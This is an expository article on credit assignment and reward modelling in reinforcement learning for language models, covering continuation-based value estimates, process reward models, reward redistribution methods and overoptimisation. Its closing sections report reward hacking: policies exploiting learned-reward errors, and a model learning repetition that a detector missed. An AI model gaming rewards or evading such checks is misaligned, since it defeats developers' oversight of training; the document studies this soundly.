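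VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on both school and competition problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still matched PPO's best result in a third of the time with the smaller model and about two thirds with the larger, because it needed far fewer rounds. Using nine continuations instead of one or three improved accuracy and reduced the total time.

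Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested the critic that VinePPO replaced, using 256 continuations per prefix as the ground truth. The critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But when they sampled five possible next steps from one prefix, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. The critic may have mainly learned which problems are easy, which would explain much of the variance but wouldn't help it compare two steps in the same solution. Wang and colleagues later found that a critic could not predict whether value rose or fell, which is consistent with this explanation.

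Continuations estimate the expected value of whatever reward the program uses. A rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but the program would have to score continuations of a summary with the learned reward, so their average would contain that reward's errors. Zhang, in a survey that runs to July 2026, adds that giving text back to a model restores only the text. If an agent has already deleted a file or sent a message, continuations from an earlier point correctly estimate the expected reward from that point only if the program also restores the outside world to its earlier state.

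### Choosing where to look

VinePPO uses as much computation on routine steps as on decisive ones, although Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed.

Tran, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sampling extra continuations. They arrange the responses already sampled for a prompt in a tree, where responses with the same beginning share a branch, and average the final scores of all responses below each branching point. If four of eight responses share a first sentence and three of the four are correct, the value of that sentence is 75%. Their method outperformed PPO and GRPO on mathematical and medical questions in similar training time. However, once a response has diverged from all the others, the only final score left to average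 is its own.

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) samples continuations only where the policy seems uncertain. At every boundary between reasoning steps, it records the highest entropy among the next eight tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. This requires generating no additional text. For each group of eight responses to a problem, the method then picks five high-ranking boundaries and samples eight continuations from each.

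Eight continuations give a rough estimate, so the program pulls it towards the group's average score, as if it had seen four more continuations with that average:

value = (8 × share of successes + 4 × group average) / 12.

Suppose a correct response comes from a group in which half the responses are correct, and one of eight continuations from its midpoint succeeds. The estimated expected score at the midpoint is (1 + 2)/12 = 0.25, so the first half of the response lowered the expected score from 0.5 to 0.25, and the second half raised it to 1. GRPO would reward both halves equally. ProbePO shifts weight from the first half to the second while keeping the average weight per token the same as in GRPO.

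The table compares the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 updates. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Continuations per update | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.62 | none | not reported |
| VinePPO | 17.31 | 27,265 on average | 944 |
| ProbePO | 19.34 | at most 2,560 | 231 |

ProbePO was more accurate than VinePPO on all six tests and took 76% less training time. VinePPO did not beat GRPO on average here, although it scored higher on the test most like its training problems (43.7% against 42.6%). VinePPO's advantage in the original experiments may therefore depend on the set-up. With a 4-billion-parameter model and equal training time, ProbePO scored 1.95 points higher than GRPO on average.

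Choosing random positions for the continuations lowered ProbePO's score by 1.3 points, and leaving out the pull towards the group average lowered it by 1.2. However, entropy is only a rough guide to where value changes. Its rank correlation with how much the choice of next token affected the expected score was about 0.27.

The finisher can also change unintentionally. In one of ProbePO's settings, a continuation that reached the length limit was given a prompt for an immediate answer. Hu and colleagues point out that the average then estimates the value under this modified way of finishing. The prompt affected only 2% of continuations in their check, but a tighter limit would increase that share.

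### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network that scores the intermediate steps of an output. Once trained, it can score a prefix without any continuations. Researchers use such models to choose among finished solutions, guide a search, and provide per-step rewards in training, although a policy can learn to exploit those rewards.

The term "process reward model" covers two kinds of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for models that score the correctness of each step, and notes that other work uses it for models that predict whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls these correctness-based and value-based rewards, and lists potential-based shaping as another category.

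The kind of label determines which quantity the model learns. When people mark steps as right or wrong, the model learns correctness. The best-known collection of these labels is PRM800K, which covers solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd used continuations to label steps instead, and its labels measure value. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a later system, PRIME, removed the separate labelling stage by deriving step rewards from a model it trains on final outcomes.

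Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels for a 7-billion-parameter model, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. In the other test, the model chooses one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

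| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing one of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The order reverses between the two tests, as expected if continuations measure value and people measure correctness. The differences in the last column are small, though, and taking the most common answer among the eight solutions did better than all three models, at 66.2%. Human labels have a more substantial advantage in finding errors, especially since there were fewer of these labels.

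Continuation labels also depend on the rule for turning counts of successful continuations into labels. One common rule marks a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, the step still has a 57% chance of being marked correct. Zhang and colleagues improved on this by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

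Here too, the result depends on the model that finishes the output. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had seven models finish the same human-labelled prefixes. The resulting labels matched the human ones for 61–67% of steps, and larger models did not do better. Some wrong steps got good labels because the finishing model corrected the mistake, and some correct steps got bad labels because the model made a mistake later.

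The 2026 team then had a language model check each successful continuation and stopped counting those that explicitly corrected the step in question. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%. A process reward model trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4, and repeated relabelling by the model itself raised this to 57.4.

These researchers treat dependence on the finisher as noise, because a step is right or wrong whatever finishes the output. Setlur and colleagues disagree, arguing that a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Each view suits a different purpose. A developer who wants a tutor to show sound working needs to know which steps are correct, while one who wants to raise a policy's final score needs to know which steps help.

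Even as labels for value, small samples are unreliable. With 16 continuations and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a model to predict both the chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which indicates how far to trust that prediction. The standard deviation of the estimate is

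√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ at 0.7, this is 0.20 if κ is 4 and 0.05 if κ is 99. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model when the model was used to choose among 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems, with a penalty for uncertain steps.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that current process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is that correct steps dominate the training data, because even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious error.

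### Mistakes that later steps repair

The labelling of PRM800K stops at the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes the same idea by defining every continuation of a prefix that contains an error as erroneous. This avoids having to decide whether a step that follows correctly from a false claim is itself correct. But recent reasoning models often notice a mistake, withdraw it and reach a sound solution, which this definition still counts as erroneous.

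Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery. For each step, their model predicts a "break" probability α, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

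Suppose a doubtful step has lowered p to 0.5, and the next step has α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 because it checks and corrects the earlier work. Then p rises to 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. If the step could not repair earlier errors, p would fall to 0.45.

The formula links each step to the end of the solution, so Gan and colleagues could train on a fifth of PRM800K together with a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. Their model improved results over the one Zhang and colleagues had released by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. PRM800K's human labels are still necessary, because a solution that went wrong and recovered can end just as correctly as one that never went wrong.

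## Dividing the final score among the steps

Process reward models learn from labels for individual steps, and people or extra continuations have to supply those labels. A cheaper idea is to take the one score that the learned reward gives the finished output and split it. Reward redistribution means replacing a terminal reward R with per-step rewards that add up to it:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R.

Suppose someone asks whether the Mill Street bridge is open, a model answers "No, it has closed", and the learned reward scores the answer 2. With invented numbers, here are five ways to divide that score among the five tokens:

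| Division | No | , | it | has | closed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Change in the learned score | 1.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The requirement rules out very little, because four of the shares can take any values as long as the fifth makes the sum correct. It even allows the last row, where the comma earns 5. Each method therefore needs its own argument that its shares reflect what the tokens contributed.

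### Rewarding changes in a prediction

The best-developed argument comes from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*. They want the expected reward still to come to be zero after every step. A step's own reward then contains its whole average effect, and the learner no longer has to predict the future. They prove that a division achieves this when the expected reward for each step is the change in the expected final score:

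r_t = q_t − q_(t−1),

where q_t is the final score expected after step t. For text, this is the change in the value of the prefix.

The dull opening of summary B, for example, leads to a final score of 8 in 75% of cases and 2 otherwise. The opening gets a reward equal to its value, 6.5 (counting from zero), and the next sentence gets either 1.5 or −4.5. Those two rewards average 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4.5 = 0, as required, and the totals are still 8 and 2.

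The true values are unknown, so RUDDER trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the final return. The reward for a step is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Training has to score the prediction at every step. If it scored only the last one, the network could rely on the last state alone, which for text includes the whole text, and its earlier predictions would be useless. Neighbouring predictions also tend to share the same errors, which cancel in the subtraction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways of tracing a prediction back to its causes, but expected them to give noisier rewards because they use information from later in the sequence.

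On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ) and reward shaping. On Atari games it improved PPO's scores, most in games with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler later methods. One fits per-step rewards by least squares so that their sum matches the return, and another divides the return equally among the steps.

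### Reading the reward model at every token

A typical reward model reads a response from left to right and converts its internal state at the last token into a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same conversion at every token. A single pass then gives a score for every prefix at almost no extra cost, and each token's reward is the change:

r_t = s(x, first t tokens) − s(x, first t − 1 tokens).

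These per-step rewards add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt with no response. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't affect their ranking. The subtraction also cancels the arbitrary constant in a learned reward.

RED resembles RUDDER, but its network isn't trained to predict the final score from a prefix. Each step's share therefore depends on whatever the learned reward returns for unfinished text.

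The rule is potential shaping, with the learned score of the prefix as the potential. That makes it possible to say exactly what it does inside PPO. With V as the critic's value, the temporal-difference error becomes

δ_t = r_t + [V(new prefix) + s(new prefix)] − [V(old prefix) + s(old prefix)],

where r_t is now the original terminal reward, and both V and s count as zero after the last token. This is the error that plain PPO would compute if its critic predicted V + s. RED therefore amounts to giving the critic a head start, with the reward model's opinion of each prefix as its first guess. If that opinion is good, the critic has less to learn.

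Yuan and colleagues attributed part of their model's collapse to a critic copied from a reward model, and RED could collapse in the same way on long reasoning. Li and colleagues tested RED on shorter tasks, answering questions and summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the average learned reward after training. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Starting model and task | PPO | PPO with attention weights | PPO with RED |
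|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, questions | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 |
| LLaMA 7B, summaries | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, summaries | 0.62 | not tested | 1.67 |

RED came first in every row, though its lead with LLaMA on summaries was tiny. The results with GPT-4 as judge only partly matched this ranking. On questions, GPT-4 chose the LLaMA policy over its starting model 59.5% of the time when the policy was trained with RED and 33.5% when it was trained with plain PPO. On summaries with Llama 3, the rates were 78.5% with RED and 79.0% with plain PPO.

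The gain was smaller with RLOO, at 0.33 points for LLaMA on questions. RLOO usually uses only the total score, which doesn't change when it is divided among the steps, and it has no critic that could benefit from the division, so a small effect is expected. Li and colleagues instead point to RLOO's dependence on the samples that form its baseline.

They also added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Even with noise as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, the policy did better than with a single reward at the end. So the shares don't have to be accurate. But the noisy rewards still contained the original shares, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the shares' accuracy and how much from reward arriving earlier.

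### Attention weights

The second column of that table belongs to Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a language model, attention weights determine how much the representation of each token draws on the others. Chan and colleagues take the weights in the last layer of the reward model at the position where it produces the score, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. A token with weight α_t receives

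r_t = α_t · R.

The reward model already computes these weights, which is why the title includes the word "free". The method can also divide only a fraction β of R among the tokens according to their attention weights and give the rest at the end. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention earlier, while fitting the reward. Its weights come from a network that predicts future states, and they guide how the fitted reward is spread over a trajectory.

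Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this treats good and bad parts of a response alike when both attract attention. The problem is worse because preferences don't determine the score's zero point. In the bridge answer, "No" has half the attention and earns 1.0 of the 2 points. If we subtract 5 from every score, which changes no comparison, the answer scores −3 and "No" gets −1.5, the largest penalty in the response.

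### Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, borrow a rule from cooperative game theory, where the question is how to divide a team's earnings among its members. The Shapley value pays each member the average amount by which they raise the earnings on joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For N pieces of text, piece i receives

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

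where the sum runs over all sets S of the other pieces and v(S) is the learned reward of a response containing only the pieces in S. The program fills the places of the missing pieces with blanks, and v of nothing is defined as 0. In any one order the increases add up to the score of the full response, so their averages do too. Shares can be negative, and a piece that never changes the score gets nothing.

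The exact calculation requires the score of every subset: 32 scores for five tokens and about a trillion for forty. Cao and colleagues therefore divide short responses into tokens, medium ones into phrases and long ones into sentences. They also group the pieces, and when calculating one piece's share they include or exclude each of the other groups as a whole, which leaves fewer combinations to score. They report faster learning and higher final rewards than with attention weights or a single reward at the end.

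*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), by one of SCAR's authors, presents SCAR as a solution to the problem that reward models have not been trained on prefixes. That seems doubtful, because a response with blanks in the middle is at least as unfamiliar to a reward model as one that stops early.

### When later text changes an earlier share

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both state that their divisions leave the best policy unchanged. This is true for the total return, but PPO weights each step only by the rewards from that step onwards. Leaving out the earlier rewards is harmless if they were fixed before the policy chose the step, but in both methods they were not yet fixed at that point.

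Suppose a summary opens with "The Mill Street bridge is closed", which scores 5 by itself. The policy can add a repetition that would also score 5 by itself, or a new fact that would score only 1 by itself.

| Second sentence | Score of the summary | Shapley share of the first sentence | Shapley share of the second | Change in score at the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers cannot use the bridge." | 5 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 0 |
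| "Repairs will take four months." | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | **2** |

The new fact makes the better summary, but most of its benefit goes to the first sentence. The standard update doesn't count that share when the policy chooses the second sentence, so it favours the repetition, 2.5 to 1.5. Rewarding the change in score favours the new fact, because the first sentence keeps its 5 points whatever follows.

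Attention weights have the same problem, since a new token can draw attention away from earlier tokens and also changes the score being divided. Chan and colleagues' proof uses a potential computed from the finished response, and a prefix determines that potential only if the policy always completes the prefix the same way. Mixing in the undivided score helps. An even mixture gives the repetition 3.75 and the new fact 4.25, which restores the correct order. It is unclear how often such reversals happen in real training.

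### From sentences to tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether a finer division is better at all. Readers judge claims, refusals and tone, which are properties of sentences or larger units, and their choices are noisy. Dividing a noisy score among hundreds of tokens may turn quirks of the reward model into training signals. Their method divides the score among sentences, then allows limited differences within each sentence:

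1. The program deletes one word from a sentence, in up to three different ways, and records how much the learned reward changes and how far the sentence's numerical representation moves.
2. From these changes, a regression estimates an influence vector for the sentence, which describes how shifts in its meaning affect the score.
3. A formula based on Nash bargaining, another idea from game theory, converts the vectors into positive shares that add up to 1.
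4. A small network, trained together with the policy, splits each sentence's share among its tokens.

If two influence vectors are perpendicular, the formula makes their shares proportional to their lengths, so lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%. Reversing a vector does not change its length, so the shares measure how sensitive the score is to each sentence, regardless of whether it helps or harms.

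The implementation doesn't actually hand out these rewards. It computes one advantage A for the response, as usual, and rescales it for each token:

A_t = A · [(1 − m) + m · clip(w_t / average w)],

where w_t is the token's share, m sets the strength of the adjustment, and "clip" limits extreme ratios. With m = 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets 1.5A and one with half the average gets 0.75A (if neither ratio reaches the limit). No token in a good response gets a negative weight. Because the rescaling depends on the whole text, it can also change the average update, and the shaping theorem doesn't cover it.

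Chen and colleagues trained two smaller models with each method and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the results. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58.1 – 28.4 | 56.8 – 29.8 |
| Attention weights | 50.9 – 31.8 | 50.9 – 31.5 |
| SCAR | 45.6 – 35.3 | 46.3 – 35.6 |

S2T-RLHF's lead was less consistent when a reward model judged the outputs of a 9-billion-parameter model. It beat standard PPO on all five sets of prompts, but lost to attention weights on two and to SCAR on one. In a run with a high learning rate, the training reward under both attention weights and SCAR fell below zero for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. This supports the warning about fine divisions, but Chen and colleagues present it as a single illustrative case.

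### Scores already inside a policy

Another method needs no separate reward model, because a policy trained with DPO already contains a score for each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains what these scores mean.

Let V\*(prefix) be the most that any policy can expect from a prefix onwards, counting the rewards still to come minus the KL charges still to come. After the last token it is zero. At each prefix, the best policy raises or lowers the starting model's probability for a token according to what the token gains:

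π\*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · e^([r + V\*(new prefix) − V\*(prefix)] / β).

This is the formula behind DPO, applied to one token instead of a whole output. Taking logarithms gives

β log [π\*(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)] = r + V\*(new prefix) − V\*(prefix).

Summing the token scores over the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves R − V\*(x). In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, V\*(x) cancels, as Z(x) did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. The token scores are therefore another way to redistribute R, up to a constant for each prompt. They have the same form as RUDDER's ideal division, except that they use the value function of the best policy under the KL penalty instead of the current policy's.

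In the bridge example, let the starting model begin with "No" or "Yes" equally often. Answers that begin with "No" score 2, the others score 0, and nothing later makes a difference. With β = 1,

V\*(x) = ln(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) = 1.43.

The best policy says "No" 88% of the time. The token "No" has a score of ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57, which is 2 − 1.43, and "Yes" has a score of −1.43. Every later token has a score of zero, so all the credit goes to the token that decided the outcome, even though the readers judged only whole answers.

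That describes the ideal policy, but a real one is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and the loss still constrains only the sums. To make "No, it has closed" more likely than "Yes, it is open", training could raise the probability of "No", or that of "closed" after "No, it has". Which tokens get the credit then depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless report that DPO performs some credit assignment in practice, and that using a DPO-trained policy to search for high-probability responses gave better results than its ordinary output.

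Reinforced Token Optimization, the method of *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), derives token-level rewards from preference data and then uses them in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues object that it inherits the weaknesses of DPO's model of preferences and needs several stages of training. There is also a limit on what such rewards can do by themselves. Suppose PPO receives only the log-ratios of a DPO policy as rewards, with the same β and the same starting model. It then maximises the average of

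β log [π_DPO / π_ref] − β log [π / π_ref] = −β log [π / π_DPO],

and the best it can do is to copy the DPO policy. To improve on that policy, the second stage needs something else, such as a weaker penalty or an additional score for the whole response. Either one changes the objective.

PRIME's step rewards rest on the same per-token reading, but its model learns from right or wrong final answers instead of comparisons.

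The log-ratios can also be too small to use. Many developers save memory with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains only small added matrices. Lafuente-Mercado (*ARCA*, 2026) argues that LoRA keeps a policy so close to its starting model that the differences in token probabilities vary little from token to token. Rescaling them to add up to 1 then produces either nearly equal weights or a few meaningless spikes. ARCA instead weights each token by how much the added matrices change the model's internal state at that token.

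### Whether a division adds information

All these methods face the objection that shares derived from the final score can't contain any information that the score doesn't. A theorem by He and colleagues strengthens this objection, because it implies that even the true per-step rewards would leave the average policy-gradient update unchanged.

The objection is correct for equal shares, which anyone can compute from the score and the length. It doesn't apply as stated to the other methods, which also use the reward model's scores for prefixes, its attention weights or its scores for altered responses. None of this information comes from new human judgements. But a network trained on many comparisons may have learned that "No" matters more than a comma, and the single score for one response doesn't reveal that.

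Equal shares are therefore a useful control, which Chan and colleagues included. They kept the total reward and PPO's settings the same and changed only how the reward was spread over the response. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and policy | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
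| Reddit summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, equal shares produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which tokens mattered. On film reviews, however, equal shares did worse than a reward given only at the end, and attention weights did clearly better. When Chan and colleagues took the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model, the result was about the same as with a reward only at the end. The reward model's attention apparently contained useful information for that task, where the reward came from a classifier of positive and negative reviews and not from comparisons. On summaries, the differences are within the margin of error.

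Why would equal shares help at all? PPO's λ is a likely reason. In a 150-token response with λ = 0.95, a score that arrives at the end has a direct weight of 0.95¹⁴⁹, or about 0.0005, in the first token's advantage. With equal shares the weight is

(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴⁹) / 150 ≈ 0.13,

which is almost 280 times as large. This fits another of Chan and colleagues' experiments, in which they forced the film reviews to be longer. With a reward only at the end, more runs failed as the reviews grew to 140–160 tokens, though the successful runs did about as well as on shorter reviews. Every method that spread the reward stayed stable, including equal shares. But Chan and colleagues did not search widely for better settings, and raising λ for the critic, as Yuan and colleagues did, addresses the same weakness without dividing anything.

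Less noise can explain some of RED's gains too. Without a critic and with λ = 1, RED only uses the learned score of the prefix as a baseline, and in the example with binary choices even a perfect baseline only halved the noise variance. Larger gains have to come from the critic's head start. Li and colleagues' main comparisons include neither equal shares nor a better-trained critic, so they don't show whether RED helps because its division is informative or because it makes up for a weak critic.

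Chen and colleagues tested equal shares in one stage of their method at a time, against standard PPO:

| Division among sentences | Division within sentences | Wins (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Learned | 53.3 | 38.3 |
| Equal | Learned | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| Bargaining | Equal | 48.5 | 39.1 |

Replacing the bargaining formula with equal shares lowered the win rate by only two percentage points, a small drop given that it is the most elaborate part of the method and also the slowest. An S2T-RLHF update took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for standard PPO, 13.2 with attention weights and 27.0 with SCAR, and most of the extra time went on scoring the altered sentences. All methods had the same number of updates. Standard PPO could make about 180 updates in the time S2T-RLHF takes to make 100, and the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with them.

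## What happens when the learned score is wrong

A policy trained on a learned reward picks up that reward's errors. Gao and colleagues proved that small errors in the reward make the policy of their summariser, RELIS, only slightly worse, but the proof's main condition is hard to meet.

### A bound for small errors

The theorem is about ranks. If an input has N possible summaries, the best has rank N and the worst has rank 1. Two errors matter:

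- The ranking error ε is the largest difference between the learned rank and the true rank of any possible summary.
- The training error δ is how far the policy's average learned rank stays below N, however long it trains.

By the definition of δ, the policy's average learned rank is at least N − δ. No summary's learned rank exceeds its true rank by more than ε, so the average learned rank is at most the average true rank plus ε. Together these give

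average true rank ≥ N − δ − ε.

With 1,000 summaries, a ranking error of 20 and a training error of 10, the policy's summaries have an average true rank of at least 970. A similar proof works for scores, but ε then counts twice, because the learned reward may also score the best output too low.

The difficulty is that ε is a maximum over every possible summary, and RELIS learned from only 3,000 of the millions possible for each document set. Gao and colleagues mention a sorting-based ranking algorithm that meets the condition if it gets enough comparisons, but sorting millions of summaries requires comparing each one at least once.

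Suppose the learned ranking of 1,000 summaries is perfect, except that it puts the worst summary first. It still orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, and its correlation with the true ranking is 0.994, compared with 0.62 for RELIS. Yet a policy trained perfectly on this ranking would write the worst summary every time, and because ε is 999, the theorem guarantees only a rank of at least 1.

A less thorough search does better. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If all 1,000 summaries are equally likely, the average true rank of the one it keeps is:

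| Summaries drawn | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true rank | 501 | 901 | 940 | 896 | 368 | 8 |

The learned rank rises along this whole row, but true quality rises only while the overrated summary is unlikely to be drawn.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Using people would have required too many judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

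The gold score rose at first and later fell, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. They expressed it in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For PPO, the best fit was d(α − β ln d).

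Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the original but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, though this result may depend on the training settings.

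Random error alone would not explain the fall in true quality. If the learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher learned score still raises the true score, but more slowly. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of learned score raises the true score by half a point on average. For quality to fall, some outputs must have errors of another kind, like the overrated summary in the example.

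Training directly on comparisons does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. The formula that describes over-optimisation in PPO also fitted these methods' win rates well. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained a reward for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier language model. As the policy's reward rose, its results on Codeforces programming problems got worse. DeepSeek-AI therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

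### How far a number of comparisons can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. If K is the limit on KL distance, the average gain over the original policy is at most

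σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as √(2 ln m). Keeping the policy within a KL distance of K has a similar effect to choosing among about e^K samples.

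Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a group of √(2M) responses comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and M are large. Depending on which of the two results is closer to practice, ten times as many comparisons justify searching through three to ten times as many candidates, and searching further risks over-optimisation.

The formula was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each learned reward, the gold score was measured on 128 new prompts to find the number of samples at which it peaked. With the smallest model and noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns from more comparisons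 clearly diminish. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

The gold model labelled all the data, and the experiment selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. None of the test responses appeared in the comparisons, although in the theory the policy can learn only about responses that do. The good fit therefore depends on the networks generalising to new responses in a way the proof does not describe.

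### Faults that share a good final score

Terminal reward can itself reinforce faulty steps. Averaging over many outputs prevents this only if the fault tends to lower the final score. A calculation mistake usually lowers it, but pointless repetition before a correct answer may not, nor may a wasted search by an agent that later succeeds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists correct answers reached through incorrect logic among the failures that researchers commonly report.

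Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a sudden failure of this type in *Stop Summation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and an extra-large process reward. Up to step 360, no correct response was highly repetitive. At step 361 a few were, and they earned the full reward for correctness. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. Withholding that reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed. The process reward model had not learned to recognise repetition either.

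### Rewards that add up with every step

In that example, the reward for correctness did not depend on how much text the model repeated. If a system adds up scores for separate steps, extra steps can earn more reward. A constant added to each step's score can have a similar effect, and comparisons of equal-length outputs cannot determine that constant.

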